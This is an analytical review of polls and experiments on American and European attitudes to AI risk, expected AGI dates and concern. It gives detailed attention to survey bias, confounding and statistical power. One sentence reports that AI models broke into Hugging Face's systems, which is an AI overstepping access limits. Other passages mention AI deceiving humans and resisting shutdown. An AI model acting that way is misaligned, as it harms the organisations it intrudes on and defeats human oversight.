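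Acquiescence would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between voters and students. If 40% of each group were truly in favour and no student agreed from habit, half of the remaining voters would have had to agree from habit for the total to reach 70%. A weaker habit could still explain part of the gap.

Other surveys show signs of something similar. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even at the risk of an arms race with China, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. If they saw the two policies as conflicting, those who supported one would tend to oppose the other, but the correlation was only −0.05. Respondents may have seen no conflict, since a country can spend more on weapons while negotiating limits on them. But some people tend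 to agree with any statement, which raises the correlation and could have hidden a conflict that respondents did see.

Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2025. About 2,800 people rated statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3. Ratings averaged 1.2 for the statement that AI poses severe dangers and 1.0 for the statement that society should focus on ethical problems such as bias instead of more speculative harms. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, even though the second seems to play down the dangers in the first.

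Acquiescence could explain part of that result, but not all of it. A third statement, that developers should speed up AI to gain its benefits, averaged −0.3, and people who agreed with it tended to disagree with the warnings. Respondents who said yes to everything would have agreed with this statement too. Respondents also seem to have read the wording, since average agreement with the ethics statement rose from 1.0 to 1.4 when Rethink Priorities removed its comparison with speculative harms. Jamie E and David_Moss conclude that many people are worried about both kinds of harm, and the results support this conclusion.

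### Polls that advocates commission

Another possible weakness of the 70% figure is that YouGov did the poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation of AI. A client can choose the wording and order of the questions, and publish only the results it likes. Asking a series of questions about AI disasters first, for instance, would make people more likely to agree that extinction should be a priority.

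Voters and students saw the same sentence, so its wording cannot explain why voters agreed more, though question order might. Pollsters without an interest in the outcome also find very high support when they ask about AI alone. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. High agreement seems to come at least as much from the form of the question as from who pays for the poll.

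Funding did not lead Zhang and Dafoe to exaggerate public concern either. They reported that the public gave AI a low priority, even though one of their funders was Good Ventures, a foundation that has supported work on AI risk.

### Polls after the summer of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. If people give little priority to AI because its dangers seem hypothetical, a real incident might change that. Gallup's July interviews, which ended on the 19th, and Pew Research Center's June survey were both completed before the disclosure, so the large rise in worry since 2021 must have other causes.

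Polls taken afterwards found wide concern about loss of control. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

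In the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. These answers reflect how fast people want AI to develop rather than how fast they expect it to.

None of these results shows how much the incidents changed opinion, which would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after them. CBS News and YouGov did ask about jobs in both May and September. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on 2,064 interviews between 13 and 15 May, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in September people still tended to think so. But this is a poor test, because a break-in by AI models has little to do with jobs. By September, technology executives were also calling for a slowdown and candidates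 were arguing about data centres, either of which could have raised concern without any incident.

After the incidents, voters' top priorities were still the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, ahead of AI, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 29 October 2026).

### Outside the United States

Europeans were at least as cautious about AI as Americans in the last decade. In a 2017 European Union survey that Zhang and Dafoe used for comparison, 88% agreed that robots and AI require careful management, with agreement ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. Because this statement is easy to accept, in Europe as in the United States, these figures do not show how Europeans ranked AI against other problems.

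Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). On average 23% named the economy, more than twice the share who named work, politics or safety, the next most common answers, according to *Gallup*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbomb. AI was not among these leading answers, though Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) mentions "technological disruption" among the pressures on governments.

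Much less research exists on what people elsewhere think about advanced AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. About 28% were about the United States, and no other country accounted for more than 10%. The studies covered AI in general and uses such as healthcare and policing, but hardly any covered AGI. There is very little evidence on whether Indians or Germans, for example, are more worried if they expect AGI sooner.

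### Why worried people put other problems first

People seem to judge national problems largely by their own lives. In the 107 countries, Newsbomb reports, whether people named the economy as the main problem had little relation to economic growth and a much stronger relation to how they felt about their household income. Many Americans expect AI to harm the country but have not felt the harm themselves. Although 71% expect fewer jobs overall, only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

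Gallup also asks about "today", so someone certain that AI will cause a disaster in 2035 could still name prices as the most important problem. Expected dates should matter most for this kind of question, because a nearer disaster is easier to see as a present problem. But the public already gave very early dates in 2018, so many people must need more than an early date to put AI first.

Others may doubt that anything will be done. In May 2026 two-thirds of Americans told CBS News and YouGov that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Because of such doubts, some of the 28% who named the government as the country's main problem in July may have had AI partly in mind.

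Expecting AGI sooner could also make people more worried without changing their answer to Gallup. Suppose a woman's worry is 3 out of 10 about AI and 8 about the cost of living. She then becomes convinced that AGI is five years away, and her worry about AI rises to 6. A survey question about worry would record a large change, but she would still tell Gallup that the cost of living is the most important problem.

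## When the public expects human-level AI, and how that relates to concern

Many Americans who put other problems ahead of AI still expect human-level AI within a few years. The earliest dates come from a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks Americans' views on AI systems, including whether such systems deserve moral concern. Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute (2023), the research organisation that runs the survey, asked 1,099 adults to guess "how many years from now" the first artificial general intelligence would appear. The median answer was two years, compared with five for both "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence".

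People who follow the subject closely gave much later dates. AI researchers surveyed in the same year gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The Sentience Institute pointed out that in December 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032. As in 2018, the public both gave early dates and treated AI as a low priority.

### Dates from other polls

Other polls give later dates. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported a poll by the research company Public First that asked Americans when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be developed. Fifty-five percent expected one by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

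In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes first whether they expected human-level AI, and then when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and this group generally expected it to take more than 20 years.

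In a newer American poll, respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI and estimated when each would arrive. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The survey defined "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans. Three-quarters of respondents thought developers would build expert-level AI, and two-thirds thought they would build superhuman AI, though respondents expected it much later.

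### Why some of the dates are so early

Part of the reason is how researchers count "never". The AIMS medians leave out everyone who gave that answer. If 30 out of 100 people expected AGI, typically in five years, and the other 70 said it would never come, the median would still be five years. The Swedish question skews the results the other way, because someone who gives such AI a 40% chance has to answer that it will not happen.

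Vague terms also seem to affect the dates people give. The Sentience Institute deliberately left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, though the two dates should have been about the same if they had understood AGI as AI that matches humans. The institute suggests that people expect AI to become general first and human-level shortly afterwards. Many people may simply have thought that "general" sounded less demanding than "human-level".

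The matching median dates for superintelligence and human-level AI are also odd. Excluding "never" answers could explain this too. People who answered "never" for superintelligence are left out of its median but may still be counted in the one for human-level AI, so the superintelligence date comes from a group more inclined to expect advanced AI.

In Public First's poll, 55% of respondents expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, but about half of them, or 28% of all respondents, said that someone had already developed one. Among respondents who did not say this, about 38% expected one by the end of the 2030s. The 28% have no reason to find the early date alarming, since they believe human-level AI has arrived and they have seen no catastrophe.

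A loose idea of intelligence can also lead people to predict later dates. More than 40% of Public First's respondents thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Someone with that view might see an AI outperform every scientist and still say that human-level AI was decades away.

Answer scales are a weaker explanation. The AIMS question had no list of options and still produced the earliest dates, although people who have to name a number of years may favour small round ones. Bryson Gillette offered seven options besides "not sure", and four of them were "already exists" or periods within the next ten years, so a person choosing one of the seven at random would have had a 57% chance of giving an early date. But the Swedish scale also consisted mostly of short periods, and people who expected AI to do every job still tended to choose the longest period.

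Many respondents have probably given little thought to when human-level AI will arrive. In Public First's poll, 44% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence. About half said AI was developing faster than they had expected, yet the share who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s did not rise, though it should have if people based their dates on the progress they saw. Careless guesses are not necessarily early, so they cannot by themselves explain the early dates, but they do make any link between dates and concern harder to detect.

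### Early dates without high priority

The Sentience Institute argued that if people expect AGI within about five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. When asked about AI alone, 49% of its respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% too slow, and 52% were concerned that AI might end the human race. Of those with an opinion, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development. But 37% agreed with a statement opposing the same regulation, so some people must have agreed with both.

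Many Americans therefore expect human-level AI early, and many are concerned about AI. The puzzle is mainly why AI ranks low among their priorities. Other problems can rank higher even for people who are worried by an early date.

People may also be thinking of different kinds of AI when they give a date and when they say what worries them. Public First found that Americans worried most about misinformation, which existing systems can already produce. Someone who worries mainly about misinformation has no reason to worry more if they expect human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2050.

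People who think a superintelligent AI would be hostile may still think it unlikely to cause human extinction. Public First asked respondents to suppose that someone had built a superintelligent AI within the next thirty years. In that case, 47% thought it would probably seek power for itself, and 40% thought it would actively try to destroy human civilisation. But only 22% gave superintelligence more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years, compared with 30% for climate change. These answers are compatible, since a superintelligence might never exist, or might try to destroy civilisation and fail.

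In Sweden, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job (28.4%), so at least some must have expected the first without the second. These views can be consistent, because a machine could be dangerous without being able to do physical work such as repairing a roof. But asking these people when AI will be able to do every job would reveal little about when they expect it to become dangerous.

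### Do people with earlier dates worry more?

The most direct test would compare concern between people who expect human-level AI sooner and those who expect it later, holding age, education, AI use and knowledge constant. Pollsters rarely publish this comparison, even without those controls.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses the same 1,099 people who gave their expected dates in the AIMS supplement. It measures perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for banning some advanced forms of it, which are both strong correlations for an opinion survey. The study's statistical models also account for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI, but not for expected dates.

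These figures still help to show how large a link to expect. If dates affected support for a slowdown only by changing how risky AI seemed, then:

correlation of dates with slowdown support = correlation of dates with perceived risk × 0.60

Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the correlation between expected date and risk estimate was −0.25. If that correlation were the same among the public, the correlation between expected date and support for slowing AI would be about −0.15. An analysis of the existing answers from the 1,099 respondents would almost certainly detect a correlation of that size.

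Exposure to AI probably does little to create or hide a link between when people expect human-level AI and how concerned they are. The study measured exposure by how often people interacted with AI and read or watched material about it. People with more exposure perceived slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11). If they also tended to expect human-level AI sooner, exposure would make people who gave early dates look slightly less worried. But even a correlation of 0.3 between exposure and early dates would shift the correlation between early dates and perceived risk by only about 0.03.

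The Swedish survey does have results with background characteristics held constant, though they concern general expectations of AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and found three groups:

| Group | Share | Expect major medical advances | Expect mass unemployment | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
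| Optimists | 47% | 96% | 21% | 11% |
| Ambivalents | 42% | 81% | 70% | 65% |
| Sceptics | 11% | 33% | 8% | – |

Among people of the same age group, gender and level of education, those who rated their own AI knowledge as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. They had only 1.25 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents, a difference that chance could explain. Self-rated knowledge was therefore linked to expecting AI to change a great deal, but only weakly to being hopeful rather than worried. The researchers did not use the question about AI that can do every job to form the groups, so the groups do not show whether people who expected such AI were more worried than others.

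### How knowledge could produce a link

Suppose a pollster did find that people with earlier dates were more worried. Knowledge of AI could be the common cause. Bryson Gillette tested its respondents on what current AI can do and divided them by their scores:

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Expect developers to build superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 54% |
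| Call possible extinction a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |

People with higher scores were more likely both to expect superhuman AI and to see the risk of extinction as a reason not to build it. An invented example with stronger differences shows how this can affect a survey. Of 1,000 people, half know a lot about AI and half know little.

| Invented example | Expect AGI by 2035 | Very worried among them | Expect AGI later | Very worried among them |
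|---|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Low knowledge | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

Within each knowledge group, the date people expect AGI makes no difference to how worried they are. When the groups are combined, people who expect AGI by 2035 are almost twice as likely to be very worried, because most of them come from the high-knowledge group, whose members are more worried whatever date they expect. A poll that published only the bottom row would seem to show that expecting AGI early causes worry.

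When there is no link within the groups, the overall correlation is the product of two others:

correlation of early dates with worry = correlation of knowledge with early dates × correlation of knowledge with worry

Here, a common cause would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.41, or about 0.24. Both correlations must be fairly large for a common cause to produce much of a link.

The differences are smaller in Bryson Gillette's poll. Suppose that within each of its three knowledge groups, people who expected superhuman AI were no more likely than others to call extinction a good reason not to build it. Across the whole sample, about 67% of those who expected superhuman AI would then call it a good reason, compared with 64% of the rest. Knowledge would produce a gap of only three points, so it would not by itself explain a gap of 15 points in a poll. This calculation covers whether people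 expect superhuman AI, not when, and three broad groups are a crude measure of knowledge, so knowledge could produce a larger gap between people who expect different dates.

The knowledge score also partly measures belief in dangerous AI, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent people from shutting it down. That belief is a reason to worry, so comparing only people with equal scores might hide part of a real link between expecting human-level AI early and being concerned about it.

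Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, however, 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 20% of those who said they had none. The self-rated experts and advanced group were also unusually likely to support unrestricted development (46%). Holding self-rated knowledge constant could therefore have the opposite effect from holding test scores constant.

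### An analysis the public data would allow

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, makes its survey answers and analysis code public for other researchers to use. An analyst could compare people who said "never" with those who gave a date, to see whether concern depends on expecting AGI at all. Among people who gave a date, the analyst could rank the answers from earliest to latest, so that one person who wrote 10,000 years would not dominate the result.

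The survey has several measures of concern to compare with those ranks, including worry about the end of the human race, perceived harm to future generations and support for slowing AI. Respondents also gave three dates. If people who expect AGI early do not also expect human-level AI early, the dates are mostly noise, and a weak correlation with concern would mean little.

AIMS data can also be used to check knowledge of AI without relying on people's ratings of themselves. Respondents reported whether they had heard of 13 real AI companies, systems and technical terms, and of three invented ones, such as "Talos Systems". An analyst could subtract the share of invented names each person claimed to know from the share of real ones. Someone who claimed to know all 16 would score zero, while someone who recognised six real names and no invented ones would score 0.46. Recognising names shows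 only shallow knowledge, but unlike Bryson Gillette's test, this measure gives no credit for believing that AI is dangerous.

The analyst should control for this score and for age, gender, education, politics and AI use, but not for trust in AI. People may trust AI less because they expect it to become powerful soon, so controlling for trust could remove part of the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

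## Experiments that change what people are told about timing and risk

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that American workers who expect AI to do more of their work also expect higher unemployment, and so do staff at the AI company Anthropic. This correlation cannot show whether persuading people that advanced AI was closer would make them worry more. Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2018 survey of Americans, and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, tested this in March 2024 by giving randomly chosen groups different forecasts.

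### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text called this "transformative AI" and was intended to differ between the groups only in the year of its arrival, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date.

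Participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies. The table combines the abstract, from UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), with the university's longer account of the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

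| Outcome | Effect of an earlier date | Effect of reading any forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about job loss | Generally no increase | Modest increase |
| Expected date of job loss | No meaningful change | Perhaps slightly sooner |
| Support for a universal basic income | Generally no increase | No change |
| Support for funding job retraining | Generally no increase | No change |
| Support for limits on automation | Generally no increase | No change |

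Only the middle column is about timing. People who read a forecast learned both a date and that experts thought AI could replace nurses and software engineers. Menon and Zhang found a modest rise in worry when they pooled the three groups, but the information about jobs could explain all of it.

### What a study of this size can detect

A study can miss a real effect if its groups are too small. With four equal groups, each would have about 610 people. Suppose that about half of each group say they are worried. The share will differ a little between groups by chance alone, and 95% of the time the difference will be smaller than:

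1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/610 + 0.5 × 0.5/610) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Researchers would usually treat an observed difference smaller than 5.6 points as compatible with chance. A true effect of 5.6 points would still go undetected about half the time, because the observed difference would fall below that threshold by chance. The true effect must be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

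| True difference between two groups | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% |
| 4 points | 29% |
| 6 points | 55% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 94% |

These figures apply to a simple comparison of percentages. Menon and Zhang asked people to rate their worry instead. For ratings, the equivalent of an 8-percentage-point difference is 0.16 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. Adjusting for characteristics such as age could make the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

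A null result in a study of this size makes it implausible that the earlier date raised worry by more than about 11 points, whatever the exact answers were. The observed difference must have been below about 5.6 points, or it would have been significant, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than 5.6 points above the observed one. If the two groups were equally worried, a true difference of more than about 5.6 points would be implausible.

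This is enough to reject the idea that an early forecast alarms a large part of the public. The effect could still be three or four points, which might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

### Which group worried most

Accounts of the experiment conflict about how the dates affected worry. Menon and Zhang write in their abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. UC Merced's article first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job loss within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. Neither article gives the size of any difference.

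The abstract deserves the most weight because it is Menon and Zhang's own summary of their analysis. The claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious is hard to reconcile with the abstract, and may be a loose description of the pooled result. The claim about 2060 is compatible with it, since one group can differ significantly from the control group even if the others do not.

Even so, a significant result only for 2060 would be weak evidence that a distant date is more frightening. If all three forecasts raised the share of worried people by 5 points, each comparison with the control group would have about a 42% chance of reaching significance. On average, slightly more than one of the three would do so, and chance would determine which. The pooled comparison would have a better chance, about 57%, because it compares around 1,830 people who read a forecast with the 610 who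 did not. A pooled rise in worry and a significant result for just one date are therefore roughly what three identical effects would produce.

Menon and Zhang would need to compare the 2060 and 2026 groups directly to show that the 2060 forecast worried people more. Their general conclusion about shorter timelines does not indicate that an earlier date reliably raised or lowered worry.

### Being told a date and believing it

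Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim that AI was about to take people's jobs. They also describe Americans' beliefs about automation as stubborn. Both explanations mean that many participants did not accept the date they read. A forecast can affect worry through expected dates only in two steps:

effect of the text on worry = change in expected date × effect of each year on worry

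The 2026 and 2060 forecasts are 34 years apart. Suppose that moving people's expected date one year earlier makes one more person in a hundred worried. If everyone adopted the date they read, the two groups would differ by 34 percentage points, and the study would almost certainly detect the difference. If reading 2026 instead of 2060 made the average expected date only three years earlier, the groups would differ by three points, and the study would have about an 18% chance of detecting that.

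Participants' expected dates for job loss did not change meaningfully, so the second case is closer to what happened. The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling people an early date does little to worry them, but much weaker evidence about how worried they would be if they believed it. Field's reading test in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had the same weakness, because several experts rejected the fast scenario they read.

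Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test whether the forecast's credibility mattered. A follow-up could give everyone the same date but randomly attribute it to a company executive, a panel of independent researchers or a government agency. If a more trusted source changed both expected dates and worry, credibility would be a convincing explanation for the original result. Asking participants how believable they found the forecast, then comparing worry among those who believed 2026 and those who believed 2060, would bring back confounding, because people who find a very early date believable may already be worried about AI.

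The change may also have been small because some people already expected AI earlier than the text predicted. Among Americans in the 2023 AIMS supplement who thought AGI would ever arrive, the median expectation was two years. Someone who expected AGI that soon would learn little from a forecast of 2026 and might find 2030 or 2060 reassuring. If the same forecasts worried people who had expected AGI later, the two effects could cancel out.

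*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports a similar experiment in the United States and Germany. Most respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings about the likely effects of automation reduced people's concerns, but their responses depended on their prior expectations.

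If prior beliefs were the main explanation for Menon and Zhang's result, though, the 2060 group should have been the least worried. It reportedly worried more than the others, which suggests that the explanation is credibility, or that people paid little attention to the date. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask for expected dates before the text as well as after it, then compare people given an earlier forecast than they expected with people given a later one.

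The 2060 group also had a practical reason to worry less about their jobs, because even a worker aged 30 in March 2024 would be 66 by then. If the group was no less worried about its jobs than the others, many participants probably registered that AI could replace skilled workers but paid little attention to the year. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also found that people gave similar answers about job losses whether the question covered 10, 20 or 50 years.

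People might find an early date easier to believe now than they did in March 2024, so repeating the experiment could give a different result. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and that workers who do not use the technology at work give the same figure. People who expect that much disruption may no longer find a forecast only two years ahead absurd.

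### Worry and support for policies

The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about job loss but did not increase their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that in three of Zhang's earlier experiments, raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Menon and Zhang also point to wider research in which making a danger feel closer did not necessarily increase support for measures against it.

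People may not see these policies as answers to the problem, or may doubt that the government would carry them out well. But the forecasts increased worry only modestly, so any effect on support for the policies was likely to be smaller still. If a forecast made 5 more people in 100 worried, and a quarter of those people came to support retraining as a result, support would rise by only 1.25 percentage points. The pooled comparison would rarely detect a change that small, even though worry would have changed the opinions of a quarter of the newly worried people.

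A more personal message has had more effect on policy preferences. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. It did not change their intentions to retrain or switch occupation, although workers who were more afraid of automation were already more likely to have such intentions.

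This result may differ from Menon and Zhang's because one study gave people a probability for their own job and the other gave a date for the whole economy. The studies also used different policies and ran at different times, so comparing the messages directly would require testing both in one experiment.

### From job loss to catastrophe

None of Menon and Zhang's main outcomes concerned extinction or loss of control over AI, so their result may not apply to those dangers. There are arguments that dates would matter more for those dangers, and others that they would matter less.

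The date should matter a great deal for someone's own job, because people retire. A 50-year-old worker has little to fear from job losses forecast for 2060, but a catastrophe that year could still kill that worker's children. If people did not react to the date when judging the risk to their own jobs, they might react even less when judging the risk of a catastrophe.

However, an early date can also make a catastrophe more likely, because researchers would have less time to solve the alignment problem. People who accept this argument have a reason to worry more about 2030 than about 2060, and no closely similar reason applies to job losses. Menon and Zhang's text did not make this argument, and most people have probably never heard it. An experiment could present the same extinction risk with different dates and explain to a random half of the participants why having less time for research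 increases the danger. If earlier dates raised worry only among those who read the explanation, the link between dates and concern would depend on knowing the argument.

### Concrete and catastrophic messages

Other researchers have varied the kind of harm a message describes without deliberately varying when the harm would happen. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would lead Americans to take political action on AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. They tested all 18 on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025.

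Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

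Messages about jobs scored best overall. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

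Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower its average considerably. In the mental health theme, people disliked a message from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style, but other writers might have made a stronger case for existential risk.

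The scores are also relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so an average above zero for one theme must come with an average below zero for another, even if every message is persuasive. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 8% after reading about extinction and 12% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would lose to the jobs message in the test, but it would still increase the number of signatures by more than half. If every message left the figure at 5%, people could still prefer the ones about jobs, and the test would produce a similar ranking. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to show some people one message each and a control group none, then compare how many sign in each group.

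Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that appeals about "diffuse or long-term threats" struggle to capture attention. However, their themes differ in more than timing. Job loss is also more familiar than extinction, and many people think it more likely and can picture it happening to them. An extinction message dated 2030 might have scored no better, and a message about jobs disappearing in 2060 might still have scored well. Menon and Zhang's results give some reason to expect this, since moving the date of job loss by 34 years made little difference to how worried people were.

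The researchers suggest that warnings about extinction are weak because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. The message test measured none of these. Its results also count somewhat against avoiding reminders of death as a full explanation, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind too and scored higher. The researchers attribute that score partly to current fears about global security.

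Their point about exponential growth does bear on timing. They argue that people who misjudge such growth will dismiss scenarios of very rapid AI progress as unrealistic. Menon and Zhang similarly suggest that the earliest forecast was hard to believe. Researchers could test this explanation by teaching a random half of participants about exponential growth before showing everyone an early date.

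The researchers state openly that they did the study because they want the public to press for stronger rules on AI, and several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners. They believe AI poses existential risks, but they concluded that talking about those risks, as their own side tends to do, is a poor way to win support.

### An hour at Harvard

Most people in these experiments answered after reading a few lines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of identical surveys given at the start and end of an hour-long public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which about 180 people attended. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments,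 before the audience asked questions.

Kestin and Soares, who also ran the survey, could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, and six gave a lower one.

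People who already knew the arguments changed less:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The drop among experts comes from only two people. The pattern in the other rows is much better supported, and these groups gave similar estimates before the event. The pattern also fits the small changes in Field's reading test, where the readers were experts.

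The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Even the newcomers were unusually ready to take the danger seriously, so their average change of 12 points does not predict how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans.

Forty of the people who did come answered only the first survey, so the comparison leaves them out too. They may have left early, perhaps because the talk did not convince them, or may not have bothered to answer twice. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4 points instead of 6.

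Without a control group, Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of attending. Little outside news could have changed people's estimates within an hour. But after hearing a speaker argue that AI may kill everyone, people may feel they are expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. This pressure might be strongest on newcomers, who have no firm view to defend. Kestin and Soares also waited until the end to ask about earlier exposure. People who had just learned a great deal might have decided they had known only "a little" before, which would help to create the pattern in the table.

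It would have helped to have a control group attend another talk of the same length, perhaps by someone who thinks the risk is small. If newcomers there had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would mainly show that people new to a subject tend to move towards the speaker's view. The organisers could also have written to attendees some months later, as Gates did after the interviews with researchers.

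Neither survey at the event included a question about timelines. The audience might have come to expect dangerous AI sooner, or they might have kept the same timelines but decided it would be harder to control. The rise in their risk estimates is therefore not evidence for or against a link between expected timelines and concern.

### What an experiment on researchers would need

None of these experiments randomly assigned AI researchers to see different dates, and none followed participants to see whether they changed careers. Field's test used experts, but the texts differed in much more than their dates. Golin and Rauh asked about plans to change occupation, which are weaker evidence than actual changes, and they asked workers in general. *Anticipating AI*, an experiment listed in a public register of social science studies, comes closer to career choice because it concerns beliefs about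 technological progress and decisions about learning. It was planned to run from July 2025 to the end of September 2026. The research team is withholding its outcome measures from the public entry until the study is complete, so that participants cannot find out about them.

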